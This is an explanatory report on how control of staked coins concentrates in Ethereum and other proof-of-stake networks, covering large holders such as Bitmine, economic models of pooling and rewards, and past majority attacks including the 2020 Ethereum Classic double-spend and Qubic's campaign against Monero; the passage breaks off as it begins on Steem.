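Bitwise attributes most of the new stake in 2026 to institutions, meaning exchange-traded funds, companies that hold crypto as an investment, and other large holders. Four Pillars finds that these institutions care more about keeping their assets separate, complying with regulation and controlling operations than about a higher yield. They tend to run their own validators or hire a specialist company directly, so they have little need for a liquid staking token.

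The funds still hold a fairly small share of staked ether. Grayscale, a US asset manager, began staking for its two ether funds in October 2025 and added 102,400 ETH in one day in April 2026, according to the news site index.vn. The two funds were worth $4 billion at the time, so they could have held at most about 4 percent of all staked ether. The iShares Staked Ethereum Trust held ether worth $459 million at the end of June, equal to less than 1 percent of all staked ether, according to a quarterly filing by iShares (2026).

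A new fund does not always bring a new operator. Grayscale sent its April deposit to Coinbase Prime, Coinbase's service for institutions. The newsletter Bankless reported that Coinbase had only 6.3 percent of staked ether but was the custodian of 81 percent of the crypto assets in US exchange-traded funds. A custodian does not vote with the coins it stores unless it also runs the validators, but it is well placed to win the work of running them. Coinbase has lost more share than any other exchange since 2023, and it could regain some of that share through the funds.

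### Bitmine

The largest newcomer is Bitmine Immersion Technologies, a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange whose stated goal is to own 5 percent of all ether. It began buying every week on 30 June 2025 and held 6,093,204 ETH on 29 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Strategy Holds 852,500 Bitcoin as BitMine Reports 6.09 Million Ether* (2026). Bitmine (2026) puts that at 4.98 percent of a supply of 122.3 million. If the supply were 120.7 million, the figure Bitmine used in August, it would already have passed its goal. The newer estimate is probably more accurate, since Bitwise's figures for staked ether imply a supply of about 122 million.

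A holder's share of all ether understates its voting power, because only staked coins vote and most ether is not staked. The conversion is:

share of stake = share of supply × fraction of the holding that is staked ÷ fraction of supply that is staked

On 25 October Bitmine had staked 5,227,037 of its 6,051,933 ETH, or 86 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Bitmine Immersion Technologies Values Staked Ether (ETH) at $12.3 Billion* (2026). If it staked the same fraction in November, its share was 4.98 × 0.86 ÷ 36.3, or about 12 percent of all staked ether. Staking the rest would raise its share to between 13 and 14 percent. Bitmine has indicated that it will stop buying at 5 percent of supply, so under that plan its share would not go much higher unless other stakers leave.

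| Date in 2026 | Ether held, millions | Ether staked, millions | Share of all staked ether, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | 4.17 | 1.53 | 4 |
| 18 February | 4.37 | 3.04 | 8 |
| 26 May | 5.39 | 4.71 | 11 |
| 24 August | 5.85 | 5.07 | 12 |
| 25 October | 6.05 | 5.23 | 12 |

The January figures come from the trading news site FXStreet (2026), and the next three rows come from Bitmine's (2026) February, May and August releases. The shares are approximate because measurements of total stake in mid-2026 range from about 40 to 42 million ETH. Between mid-January and the end of September, total stake rose from about 36 million to 43.8 million ETH. Bitmine added about 3.6 million ETH, nearly half of the net growth.

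Yang and colleagues' list for February 2026 does not include Bitmine, although the 3 million ETH it reported that month would have put it third, behind Lido and Binance. Bitmine had not yet launched its own validator network, so its coins may have been counted under other companies that ran validators for it. It is also possible that nobody had labelled its addresses yet. The fifty stakers on the list account for about 72 percent of the stake, so a holder of Bitmine's size could be among the unidentified rest. Either way, researchers who relied on the list would have missed one of the largest parties on the network for some time.

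Bitmine's finances can also determine what happens to all its staked coins, a risk that a pool with many depositors does not have. 21Shares, which sells crypto investment products, notes in *Ethereum staking hits a record high, creates a hidden exit risk* (2026) that Bitmine has issued preferred shares with a fixed dividend of 9.5 percent a year, and might have to sell ether to pay it. It compares this with September 2025, when the staking company Kiln withdrew about 1.6 million ETH. The queue to leave the network grew to nearly 50 days, and other stakers withdrew 400,000 ETH to get ahead of it. Bitmine has more than three times as much staked as Kiln withdrew. A sale would reduce concentration, but it would delay the exit of everyone behind Bitmine in the queue.

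### Exchanges against Lido

Shannon claimed that exchanges are a greater danger than Lido and said that, as a whole, they run about twice Lido's stake. According to Sandmark's account of the interview, Coinbase, Kraken and Binance hold around 30 percent of staked ether. Both figures look too high. The three had 17.8 percent in February 2026, and all the companies that Yang and colleagues' list classifies as exchanges had about 23 percent, almost the same as Lido. Adding Bitmine to the three gives 27 to 30 percent, so Sandmark's figure may be a better estimate for large centralised stakers in general than for exchanges.

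Lido has about 700 operators, but 34 professional companies run around 88 percent of its stake. Each of the 34 still has only about half a percent of all staked ether, far less than Binance or Bitmine, so this concentration does not overturn Shannon's ranking for an attack that has to happen quickly.

### Did control spread out or change hands?

Some of each happened, and the answer depends on whether one counts pools or operators.

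If each pool counts as one party, control of Ethereum's stake has become less concentrated. In May 2023, Lido and Coinbase together held 47 percent of the stake, well over the one third needed to block finality. In October 2026, the two largest parties, Lido and Bitmine, held about 32 percent, so they would have needed another party to join them. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, fell from 0.13 in May 2023 (equivalent to eight equal holders) to about 0.08 in February 2026 with Bitmine included (equivalent to about twelve).

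Counting by operator, there has been little or no improvement since 2023. If Bitmine directs all of its own validators and the other large stakers kept the shares they had in February, five operators could together block finality, namely Bitmine, Binance, Coinbase, Figment and Kraken. If the others instead kept the same number of coins while the total grew, Blockdaemon and Everstake would have to join, bringing the count to seven. Grandjean and colleagues also found seven in May 2023, but the members have changed. Bitmine, which had not bought any ether before the middle of 2025, is now the largest.

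Lido gathered 4.1 million ETH from its depositors in 17 months, and Bitmine bought 6.1 million in the same length of time. Lido gained share faster because total stake was much smaller in 2021. Bitmine's share still rose from 4 to about 12 percent in little more than six months in 2026. Declines were slower, but Coinbase lost two thirds of its share in less than three years. A measurement of who controls Ethereum can therefore be badly out of date after a year.

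Ethereum limits how fast a newcomer can grow by admitting at most 256 ETH of new stake per epoch, or about 57,600 ETH a day. With 43.8 million ETH already staked, a newcomer would need to add 21.9 million to hold one third. This would take about 380 days if nobody else were in the queue and nobody withdrew stake. It would take longer with other stakers waiting, and Four Pillars put the wait to enter at more than 50 days in the summer of 2026. But the queue applies only to new deposits, so control of existing stake can change without going through it, as when one staking company buys another or a pool moves its validators to a different operator.

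## Why does stake concentrate?

The most familiar explanation is compounding. A large staker earns more new coins than a small one, stakes those too, and so earns even more. Giulia Fanti and her co-authors warned in 2019 of a "rich-get-richer effect, causing dramatic concentration of wealth".

Earning more rewards doesn't by itself give a large staker more voting power, because votes depend on its share of the coins. If everyone earns 3 percent, a staker with ten times as many coins as another earns ten times the reward and still has ten times as many coins afterwards. *Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency* (Roşu and Saleh, 2020) proved that a staker's share also stays the same on average when a network pays its rewards by lottery.

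### Compounding as a lottery

In their basic model, a fixed group of investors owns all the coins and nobody buys or sells. In each round the protocol picks one investor at random, with probability equal to its share of the coins, and pays it a reward. Suppose there are 100 coins and the reward is one coin.

| Holding | Chance of winning | Share after winning | Share after not winning | Expected share |
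|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 coins | 10% | 10.89% | 9.90% | 10% |
| 1 coin | 1% | 1.98% | 0.99% | 1% |

The larger holder wins more often, but its share also falls by more in each round it doesn't win. A holder's share π rises by *R*(1 − π)/*N* with probability π and falls by *R*π/*N* with probability 1 − π, where *R* is the reward and *N* is the number of coins after the payment. The expected gain and loss cancel, so the expected future share equals the present share. Mathematicians call a process with this property a *martingale*.

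Even when an investor's expected share stays constant, luck can change the actual share a lot. If two investors start with one coin each and the reward is one coin, every final split between them is equally likely. If they start with 1,000 coins each and the same reward, their final shares are typically about one percentage point from 50%. Luck has less effect when rewards are small compared with the coins that already exist, and in an established network they are tiny.

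Tang (2022), in *Stability of Shares in the Proof of Stake Protocol*, found an exception for very small holders. In the long run, an investor whose coins are worth exactly one reward has a 13.5 percent chance of at least doubling its share and a 39 percent chance of losing at least half of it. An investor with much less than one reward will almost certainly see its share shrink toward zero, though rare winners keep the average share unchanged. This hardly affects Ethereum's validators, because a deposit of 32 ETH is hundreds of times the usual block reward.

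Roşu and Saleh also let investors trade coins in their model. Buying a coin raises the buyer's chance of winning new coins, but those new coins dilute the value of the purchased coin. For investors who care only about expected profit, these effects cancel exactly, so hoarding coins brings no advantage.

### Where the result breaks

The martingale depends on several assumptions, and some matter more than others in practice.

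Stake can concentrate if rewards grow too fast as the number of coins increases. Roşu and Saleh consider rewards proportional to *N*^γ, where *N* is the number of existing coins, and find that shares stay close to their starting values in a large network only if γ is below 1. At γ = 1 each reward is a fixed percentage of all coins, and Tang proved that one random investor then ends up with everything. This happens even though the process is a martingale, meaning that each holder's expected share stays constant. For example, a holder with 10 percent of the coins ends up with all of them one time in ten and with nothing otherwise. Ethereum is well inside the safe range, since its total rewards grow only with the square root of the amount staked.

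The chance of winning a block must be exactly proportional to stake. *Do the Rich Get Richer?* (2021) analyses one lottery design where it is not, and finds that a participant's share of the blocks converges to either 1 or 0, whatever its initial stake.

Shares also stay constant only if everyone reinvests at the same rate. A staker who sells its rewards to pay bills loses share to one who keeps them, and holders who do not stake lose share to both. But this happens slowly. If staking pays 3 percent a year, roughly what Ethereum pays, and a staker with 10 percent of the stake reinvests everything while all the others spend their rewards, its share grows to 13 percent after ten years. By contrast, Bitmine roughly tripled its share in little more than six months of 2026 by staking coins it had bought.

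The remaining assumption, a fixed group of investors, seems to matter most, judging by the data. Irresberger and Yang (2023), in *Coin concentration of Proof-of-Stake blockchains*, tallied the producers of millions of blocks on the networks NxT, WAVES, QTUM and EOS. On NxT, the number of block producers fell from over 300 to just under 200 over a million blocks, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rose almost fourfold, to about 0.20. The measures jumped when producers entered or left, whereas compounding would predict a steady climb. The producer with the largest share at the start of the NxT data had a similar share near the end.

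Irresberger and Yang counted addresses and inferred stake from blocks, so some of the jumps may only reflect owners merging or splitting their accounts. None of the four networks is as large as Ethereum, and EOS adds little evidence because it gives its 21 elected producers equal numbers of blocks by design. Even so, the pattern fits the theory. Research on the causes of concentration should therefore look at who enters, who leaves, and who votes with other people's coins.

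### Fixed costs and minimum deposits

Running a validator costs about the same whether it represents a few coins or many. In *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools*, Brünjes, Kiayias and colleagues (2018) analyzed what happens when owners can delegate their coins to pools and each pool earns rewards in proportion to its stake. Several of them worked for the company behind Cardano, a proof-of-stake network with pools built into its protocol.

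If the total reward is *R* and the operator's cost is *c*, a pool with a share σ of the stake earns *R* − *c*/σ per unit of stake. This rises with σ, so members earn more in a larger pool. For example, if the cost is 0.15 percent of all rewards, members of a pool with 1 percent of the stake keep 85 percent of what their coins earn, and members of a pool with 10 percent keep 98.5 percent.

Brünjes and colleagues proved that no equilibrium under these rules has more than one pool. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own choice. They also simulated 100 players who took turns making their best move. The players converged on a single pool after about 100 rounds, even when they started from ten pools of equal size.

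The proof assumes that members respond to any difference in return, but on Ethereum the differences become very small as operators grow. Homoliak, Hruby and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Verifier's Dilemma and Staking Pools Adversely Affect Decentralization of Ethereum*, estimate that running a full validator node costs about 20 percent of the rewards. If that figure describes a single validator with 32 ETH, an operator with 100 validators on the same machine would pay 0.2 percent, and one with 1,000 would pay 0.02 percent, leaving almost nothing to save by growing further. An operator with 1,000 such validators has less than 0.1 percent of the stake, so there would be room for more than a thousand operators that size. Fixed costs can explain why people with one validator give up or join a pool, but not why one company has 10 percent of the stake and another has 1 percent.

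The minimum deposit has a similar effect. At October 2026 prices, 32 ETH cost about $75,000, so most owners of ether can't run their own validator. An early proposal for Ethereum would have set the minimum at 1,500 ETH, which Brünjes and colleagues valued at more than $370,000 at the time. They also pointed out that if the minimum were drastically lowered, a small amount of stake might be enough to control the system.

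Owners with too few coins to run a validator can delegate them or do nothing. *Balancing Participation and Decentralization in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (2024) models agents who can pay a fixed cost to open a pool, delegate to someone else's, or stay idle for a small baseline benefit. The network's designers face a trade-off between participation, decentralisation and spending on rewards. If pools were unattractive, fewer coins would be staked, and buying a decisive share would cost less.

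### Tokens, habits and custody

Once people decide to use a pool, they have reasons to choose the one that others use. A liquid staking token is worth more to its holder if it is easy to sell and lenders accept it as collateral, and both are more likely if many people already hold it.

Suppose a large pool keeps 10 percent of the rewards and a small rival keeps 5 percent. At a yield of 2.5 percent a year, a depositor saves 0.125 percentage points a year with the rival. If the rival's token sells for 0.5 percent less because few people trade it, the depositor has to stay for four years to break even. Newcomers therefore have to offer much lower fees or some other benefit.

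This network effect fits Lido's early lead over Rocket Pool, but Lido also launched first, which could explain much of that lead. Lido has since lost share as new money came from institutions with little need for a liquid token. The effect seems strong among depositors who want to trade or borrow against their coins, and weak among the rest.

Habit also helps large pools keep their stake. Someone with 1 ETH in a pool earns about $60 a year at a 2.5 percent yield. Moving from a pool that charges a 10 percent fee to one that charges 5 percent would save about $3, which is hardly worth the time it takes to compare them. Economists call the choice not to compare *rational ignorance*.

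EOS coin holders vote for the network's 21 block producers, but in July 2018 the leading 21 represented only 8 percent of the stake, according to Brünjes and colleagues. At one point, producers who represented 2.2 percent of stakeholders could have halted the network. By the measures Irresberger and Yang used, however, EOS was much less concentrated than NxT or WAVES.

Habits like these are hard to measure. *Issuance Policy vs. Structural Events in Ethereum Staking* simulates exchanges, pools and solo stakers using data on their deposits, but it has to assume values for price expectations and opportunity costs because nobody can observe them.

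Habit helps exchanges most, because they already hold their customers' coins. When a customer agrees to stake, the exchange gains the votes without buying the coins, and its only extra costs are perhaps some servers and support staff. Roşu and Saleh argued that proof of stake avoids one cause of concentration in mining, where some miners get electricity or equipment more cheaply than others, because every buyer in an efficient market pays the same price for a coin. Their argument applies to stakers who buy their coins, so it doesn't rule out a cost advantage for exchanges.

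In April 2026, exchanges and companies that stake for institutions held 34.9 percent of Cardano's productive stake, meaning the coins in pools large enough to produce blocks regularly. The figure comes from *Where stake concentrates across the pool population*, an analysis by Input Output, the company that develops Cardano. Such firms do not always keep their advantage, as Coinbase's decline on Ethereum shows.

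### Rewards designed for a target number of pools

Brünjes and colleagues proved that proportional rewards lead to a single pool. They also designed a reward rule intended to produce *k* pools of equal size, where the network chooses *k*. Cardano uses a rule of this kind. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Pool splitting behaviour and equilibrium properties in Cardano rewards scheme* (2022), Cardano's designers regarded pooling as inevitable and built it into the protocol so that they could influence it.

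The main part of the rule caps each pool's reward, which grows with the pool's stake only up to a share of 1/*k*. If *k* is 10, a pool with 20 percent of the stake gets the same reward as a pool with 10 percent. Members of the larger pool earn half as much per coin, so they have a good reason to leave.

The other part is a bonus for *pledge*, the operator's own coins that it commits to its pool. A pool at the cap earns

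*r* = *R*/(1 + α) × (1/*k* + αλ),

where λ is the pledge as a share of all stake and α sets the size of the bonus. The operator first recovers its cost, then keeps a percentage of the profit called the margin, and the members divide the rest in proportion to their coins.

Brünjes and colleagues proved that this game has an equilibrium with exactly *k* pools, each with 1/*k* of the stake. The operators are the *k* players whose pools would make the most profit at the cap. Each can keep only the profit its pool makes beyond what the best excluded operator's pool would make. Suppose *k* is 10, α is 0 and the total reward is 1, so each full pool receives 0.1. An operator with a cost of 0.002 makes a profit of 0.098. If the eleventh-best operator has a cost of 0.004, its pool would make 0.096, so the first operator can set a margin of about 2 percent before its members would do better elsewhere.

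This result requires delegators to judge a pool by the size it will probably reach, because a new pool pays badly while its fixed cost absorbs most of its small reward. If delegators consider only a pool's present size, the players end up in a single pool even with the cap. Brünjes and colleagues simulated forward-looking players and found that they quickly reached the intended *k* pools.

They also report that on a Cardano test network with *k* set to 100 and α to 0, users had created more than 900 pools by June 2020, and the largest 100 had about 70 percent of the stake. This matches the prediction fairly well, but it counts pools rather than the operators who run them.

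### One operator, many pools

The cap applies to each pool, and the protocol has no way to identify who runs a pool. If the cap is 10 percent, an operator with 30 percent of the stake can split it among three pools and collect the full reward on each. It can also run all three on one server, which makes its costs per pool lower than those of an honest rival with only one pool. Security researchers call the use of several false identities a *Sybil attack*.

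The pledge bonus is supposed to make it expensive for one operator to run many pools. It leads delegators to prefer pools whose operators have committed a lot of their own coins, so an operator who wants many successful pools has to divide its coins among them. Brünjes and colleagues proved that the stake an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of pools it wants.

Even so, the protection is modest. In the paper's example, with ten pools and α at 0.5, the sixth-largest honest operator has about 2 percent of all coins. To take five of the pools, an attacker must put nearly that much into each, or 9.9 percent of all coins in total. The coins of the pools' other members would then give it half of the votes. An infinitely large bonus would raise the requirement only to 10 percent. With α at 0, as on the test network, the theorem guarantees no protection.

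Data from the live network count more strongly against the theory. In April 2026, 83 operators with several pools each controlled 76.7 percent of Cardano's productive stake through 449 pools, according to Input Output. Of these operators, 48 were large enough to fill a pool to the cap, and 42 of those pledged nothing. Together, those 42 gave up about 550,000 ADA (Cardano's currency) in bonuses in each five-day reward period.

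Henin (2026), an analyst of Cardano's rewards, explains why this is rational. Pledged coins earn about 0.68 percent a year, whereas the same coins earn about 2.3 percent if their owner delegates them. Exchanges and other custodians have a more basic reason, since they can't pledge coins that belong to their customers. In *Detailed per-entity descriptions grouped by archetype*, Henin (2026) divides multi-pool operators into exchanges, other custodians, wallet companies, organisations that look after the Cardano ecosystem, and independent operators.

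The cap in the pool games keeps individual pools small, but the equilibrium proof assumes that each player runs one pool, and most of the stake on Cardano is with operators that run several. Counting pools on Cardano therefore overstates the number of controlling parties, as counting validators does on Ethereum.

### Rewards for the most capable

Several newer models include forces that earlier ones left out. Ferraioli, Penna and colleagues (2025) ask in *Blockchain Monetary Policy, Strategic Participation, and the Dynamics of Decentralization* whether a network could correct an unequal initial distribution of stake by favouring capable validators, such as those with better hardware, over rich ones.

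They give each player a score that combines capability and stake, and each player's chance of winning a reward depends on that score. They prove that this chance is also a martingale, so the mix chosen at the start permanently fixes everyone's expected chances. In one of their simulated cases, the most capable of four players has 40 percent of the total capability but starts with one of 61 coins. That player's expected long-run share is about 25 percent if capability has a weight of 90 percent in the score, and 7 percent if it has a weight of 50 percent.

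In another model, players can abstain from a round, and the token's price rises with the Nakamoto coefficient of those who take part. Three players start with one coin each, and the most capable participant always wins the next coin. After two rounds the best player has three of the five coins, so taking part again would push the coefficient for a majority down to 1. It sits out a round to protect the value of its coins, and the second-best player wins. The best player then returns and wins again. After that, the coefficient is 1 whether or not it takes part, so it has no reason to abstain and wins every later coin. Ferraioli and colleagues proved that rules that almost always reward the most capable participant can end this way under every measure of decentralisation they allow.

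Sharing each reward equally among all participants avoids this, but it invites Sybil attacks. In the paper's example, a player with 9 of 17 coins splits them between two accounts. This raises the measured coefficient from 1 to 2, doubles the token price in the model, and earns the player two shares of the reward instead of one.

These are proofs and small simulations, with no test on blockchain data. Ferraioli and colleagues assume that decentralisation affects price, citing earlier research on token prices, including work on how concentration affects a token's value, and news reports, such as one about a 21 percent fall in the price of the Hyperliquid network's token. The martingale part is better supported, and they note that it is consistent with Irresberger and Yang's data.

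### Money from outside

The model in *The Financialization of Proof-of-Stake* (Perepelitsa, 2026) is the most pessimistic of the recent ones. In it, investors eventually do all the staking on Ethereum. Perepelitsa divides ether owners into investors, who split their wealth between staking and an outside investment, and consumers, who need some unstaked ether to pay for transactions.

The yield on staking is *c*/√*S*, where *S* is the total stake and *c* is a constant, so it falls as the total stake grows. Investors split their wealth between staking and an outside investment to maximise its long-run growth. If the outside investment has an expected return μ and a variance σ², and the staking yield has fallen almost to zero, they still stake a fraction 1 − μ/σ² of their wealth, because they use staked ether as a safe asset. With the values in Perepelitsa's simulation, a return of 5 percent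 and a volatility of 30 percent, this is 1 − 0.05/0.09, or 44 percent. The outside returns keep their wealth growing. Consumers have no outside returns, and once the yield is negligible they stop staking and keep their ether for transactions.

All this requires σ² to be greater than μ. If it is smaller, the amount that investors stake levels off and they don't take over. At an expected return of 5 percent, volatility has to be above 22 percent a year. Broad stock indices usually fluctuate less than that in dollars. But the model measures everything in ether, and an index priced in ether would also reflect the large swings in ether's own price, so the condition may well hold. Perepelitsa leaves the price of ether out of the model, though, so it is hard to say which volatility to use.

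More seriously, because the model leaves out the price of ether, investors in it can convert outside profits into ether without buying it from anyone. In the long run their stake grows faster than the network issues ether, so they would eventually stake more ether than exists. In reality their purchases would raise the price and slow the growth of their stake.

Perepelitsa proves how investors' staking grows with their wealth, but calls his proof of the takeover informal. His simulation, which starts with investors holding 10 percent of 120 million ETH, illustrates the same outcome. He does not test the model on data. Institutional staking grew in 2026, which is the direction the model predicts, but a takeover by investors as a class need not mean control by a few of them. The model is equally consistent with thousands of funds using separate operators and with a single large holder like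 Bitmine.

### Skipping the checks

Homoliak and colleagues studied the *verifier's dilemma*. A validator is supposed to re-execute the transactions in a block before voting for it, but the protocol cannot detect whether it did. Checking requires better hardware and takes time, and a late vote loses part of its reward. They estimate that a validator that skips the checks spends about 4 percent of its rewards on running costs, compared with 20 percent for an honest one.

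A slot-by-slot simulation of Ethereum included three strategies: honest validation, skipping the checks, and joining a pool that shares the costs. It modeled how they spread with the replicator equation, a formula from evolutionary biology in which a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its profit minus the average profit. Skipping the checks always earned more than honest validation. Pools that also skipped checks earned the most, and the simulated population quickly collapsed into one pool. This happened even when no votes were late, so the cost savings were enough to cause it.

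Skipping the checks would by itself narrow the gap between small and large operators, because it lowers the fixed cost that small ones struggle with. Stake concentrates because pool members share costs. The main danger of skipping checks is that a pool could vote for a block containing invalid transactions.

The cost figures are estimates for real hardware, but the collapse comes from a simulation. The replicator equation assumes that stakers keep switching to whatever pays more, so it has the same weakness as the single-pool theorem. Ethereum stakers have had an incentive to save costs by pooling since staking opened in 2020, yet stopping finality still takes five to seven operators, about as many as in May 2023.

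## What happened when one party gained a majority?

Nobody appears to have used a majority of the stake against Ethereum, so the evidence about majorities comes from smaller networks. Most of them use proof of work, where an attacker also needs more than half, but of the computing power, which it can rent by the hour for only as long as the attack lasts. The closest case on a network where votes are weighted by coins is the 2020 takeover of Steem.

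### How an attacker takes back a payment

The usual aim of a majority attack is a *double-spend*, in which the attacker pays someone, collects the goods or money received in exchange, and then replaces the part of the ledger that contains the payment. Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack* describes one such attack in 2020 hour by hour. Ethereum Classic, whose currency is ETC, is a small network that split from Ethereum in 2016 and kept using proof of work.

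1. From 29 to 31 July, the attacker withdrew about 807,000 ETC from an exchange to five wallets of its own.
2. At 16:36 UTC on 31 July, it began to build a private continuation of the chain. It used computing power that it had rented on NiceHash, an online marketplace, at double the usual price.
3. In the private blocks, it put transactions that moved the coins to other wallets it controlled.
4. On the public chain, between 18:00 and 02:50, it sent the same coins back to the exchange in small amounts. The exchange credited the deposits, so the attacker could sell the balance for dollars or bitcoin and withdraw the proceeds.
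5. At 04:53 on 1 August, it published the private chain. This had more computation behind it than the public chain, so computers that followed the rules switched to it.

The deposits disappeared from the ledger after the exchange had paid out for them. The attacker replaced 3,615 blocks and double-spent 807,260 ETC, worth $5.6 million. The computing power cost about $192,000, and the attacker recovered nearly half of that by earning 13,000 ETC in block rewards, worth some $90,000.

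A miner with less than half of the computing power can try the same thing, but it wastes its computation if its private chain never overtakes the public one, as *Examining Attacks on Consensus and Incentive Systems in Proof-of-Work Blockchains* (2024) points out. A miner with more than half will eventually overtake the public chain however long the exchange waits, so a longer wait only raises the cost of renting the computing power.

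### Attacks on small chains

The first five rows of the table are from *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020), which lists the attacks that were public by February 2020. Some of its data came from the Reorg Tracker, which monitored 20 proof-of-work networks for replaced blocks. The sixth row is from Bitquery, and the last two are from The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020).

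| Network | Date | Attacks | Blocks reversed | Value double-spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold | 16–19 May 2018 | – | – | $17.5 million |
| Ethereum Classic | 5–8 January 2019 | 12 | – | $1.1 million |
| Litecoin Cash | 4–7 July 2019 | 6 | 40 to 100 each | $50,000 |
| Bitcoin Gold | 23–24 January 2020 | 2 | about 15 each | $70,000 |
| Bitcoin Gold | 8–11 February 2020 | 8 | – | $120,000 |
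| Ethereum Classic | 31 July–1 August 2020 | 1 | 3,615 | $5.6 million |
| Ethereum Classic | August 2020 | 1 | about 4,000 | – |
| Ethereum Classic | 29 August 2020 | 1 | over 7,000 | – |

The January 2019 attackers double-spent 219,500 ETC, according to *Blockchain Attacks and the Fight for Immutability* (2019) by the law firm Perkins Coie. The Block describes the 7,000 blocks of the last attack as around two days of mining, but they would take about one day at the pace of the first August attack, which was about 12 seconds a block.

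Moroz and colleagues list an attack on the Expanse network that double-spent only $10 and another on Vertcoin that double-spent only $30. These may have been tests, and they suggest that attacking a very small chain cost almost nothing.

Defenders had little success. Bitcoin Gold, an offshoot of Bitcoin, lost the largest sum in the table. During the 2018 attacks, its team advised exchanges to wait for more blocks before accepting large deposits. A week later it proposed a new mining algorithm, hoping that attackers could not use their existing computing power on it. The network adopted the algorithm, but attackers still struck ten times in early 2020. The January 2020 attacks were about 15 blocks deep, just past the 12 blocks that Binance required before it let customers withdraw a deposit. Binance raised its requirement to 20.

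Some victims may have fought back. Moroz and colleagues think the eight attacks of February 2020 were three duels. One consisted of an attack, a counterattack and two more attacks, and the other two ended after the first counterattack. Nobody has identified the participants.

In Moroz and colleagues' model of this idea, the coin loses value with every attack, and the victim, typically an exchange, also loses reputation if it gives up. They proved that an attacker gains nothing by starting if the victim is sure to be the last one with a reason to fight. If the payment is $10,000 and each attack removes 10 percent of the coin's original value, a reputation loss above $1,000 is enough to ensure this. The victim would need to watch the chain constantly and have mining software ready, which few exchanges are likely to do.

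### What it costs to hold a majority

In 2018 the economist Eric Budish worked out how much a network has to pay its miners for an attack to lose money. His condition, as *Pravuil* (2021) restates it, is

*p* > *V*/α,

where *p* is the reward for one block, *V* is the attacker's expected gain, and α is the duration of the attack, net of the block rewards that the attacker earns. The network has to pay *p* with every block, whereas the attacker needs to win *V* only once. To protect payments ten times as large, the network must pay its miners ten times as much, all the time.

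Moroz and colleagues break α into parts. Miners keep joining until mining costs as much as it earns, so producing *e* blocks costs *ep* and earns *ep*. An attacker would therefore get its whole outlay back, except for two things. Renting so much computing power may raise its price by a fraction κ, and news of the attack may lower the price of the coin by a fraction Δ. The net cost of the attack is

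(κ + Δ) × *e* × *p*,

which makes α equal to (κ + Δ)*e*. If neither price moves, the attack is free, and no waiting period is long enough to prevent it.

The Ethereum Classic attack of 31 July 2020 is a check on the formula. The attacker earned about 3 ETC per block, worth about $21, and paid double the usual rental price, so κ was about 1. If the price of ETC did not fall, reversing 3,615 blocks should have cost 3,615 × $21, or about $76,000. Bitquery's figures imply a net cost of about $100,000, which is reasonably close. An attack that gained $5.6 million would have lost money only if the block reward had exceeded $5.6 million ÷ 3,615, or about $1,550, which is more than 70 times what the network paid.

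According to *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024), Budish's main conclusion is that, on the major networks, the cost of controlling enough resources for an attack is like a rent rather than a purchase price. Half of Ethereum's stake is worth about $51 billion at October 2026 prices. Financing that sum at 5 percent interest would cost about $7 million a day, and staking rewards would cover around half of it. Proof of stake differs in that slashing also puts the purchase price at risk, but only for attackers who sign contradictory votes. A majority that only censored transactions would pay just the rent.

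Borrowing $51 billion of ether would be difficult, but exchanges and staking pools already vote with other people's coins and pay no interest on them.

### Qubic's campaign against Monero

Qubic is a blockchain network that directs its miners' computers to outside work. In August 2025 it turned them to mining Monero, a privacy-focused currency that uses proof of work. Qubic reported that it sold the Monero to buy back and destroy its own QUBIC tokens and to pay its miners bonuses. It called the campaign a "51% takeover", and several media outlets repeated the claim.

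*Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) tested whether Qubic had gained a majority of Monero's mining power. Monero conceals who receives each block reward, so Lee and Kim identified Qubic's blocks from patterns in the data, records that Monero users had collected on Qubic's network, and keys that Qubic disclosed after each week. They attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, or 23.4 percent. Qubic's share approached or briefly exceeded 50 percent in a few individual hours, but it never reached 51 percent over a whole day or week.

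A miner's share of the blocks in a single hour is also a poor measure of its computing power, because Monero produces only about 30 blocks an hour and finding them is partly luck. Lee and Kim estimate that Qubic had 35 percent of the computing power during one of its stronger periods. A miner with that share would find at least half of the blocks in about one hour out of fifteen by chance. Qubic's peaks are therefore roughly what one would expect from a large minority miner, and the claim of a takeover doesn't hold up.

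The campaign still disrupted Monero. Qubic practised *selfish mining*, in which a miner keeps a new block secret and builds on it while everyone else works on the old tip of the chain. When the others catch up, the miner publishes its blocks and their work is wasted. During the campaign, Monero discarded many more blocks than usual, and some of the discarded branches were several blocks long.

Selfish mining can earn a miner more than its fair share, but only if the miner is large enough. By the standard formula, a miner whose blocks lose every tie needs at least one third of the computing power to break even. Qubic's blocks tended to reach other miners late, and its share averaged 28.3 percent in the ten periods when it seems to have been withholding blocks. Over those periods and the gaps that followed them, it earned 11,045 blocks, 4 percent fewer than the 11,505 it would have earned by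 mining honestly. It also wasted effort competing with itself at eleven heights, where Lee and Kim found that it had mined at least two blocks on the same parent. They suspect it coordinated its miners badly.

That shortfall of 460 blocks was worth about $80,000 at Monero's reward of 0.6 coins per block, which is cheap for two months of disruption and worldwide publicity. Lee and Kim raise the possibility of a *Goldfinger attack*, in which the attacker profits by damaging the target currency. That explanation doesn't fit the prices, since Monero's fell by 1 percent between 1 August and 17 October while QUBIC's fell by 43 percent. But the campaign shows a weakness in calculations like Budish's, because *V* can include the value an attacker places on attention or spite, which nobody can estimate from the ledger.

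Monero's users quickly connected to Qubic's network, reconstructed some of its secret blocks from the traffic, and tried to publish them before Qubic did. Qubic encrypted its messages and changed the keys repeatedly, and later withheld some transactions so that outsiders could not complete the blocks. In the process, its own network appears to have become more centralised. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the early publication changed which blocks Monero accepted.

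### Steem: a majority made of other people's deposits

Steem, which started in 2016, is the blockchain behind the blogging site Steemit. Holders of its coin, STEEM, elect 20 validators, called *witnesses*, and a 21st seat rotates among other witnesses. Seventeen witnesses must approve any change to the rules. Steem is therefore close to a 17-of-20 scheme with elected members.

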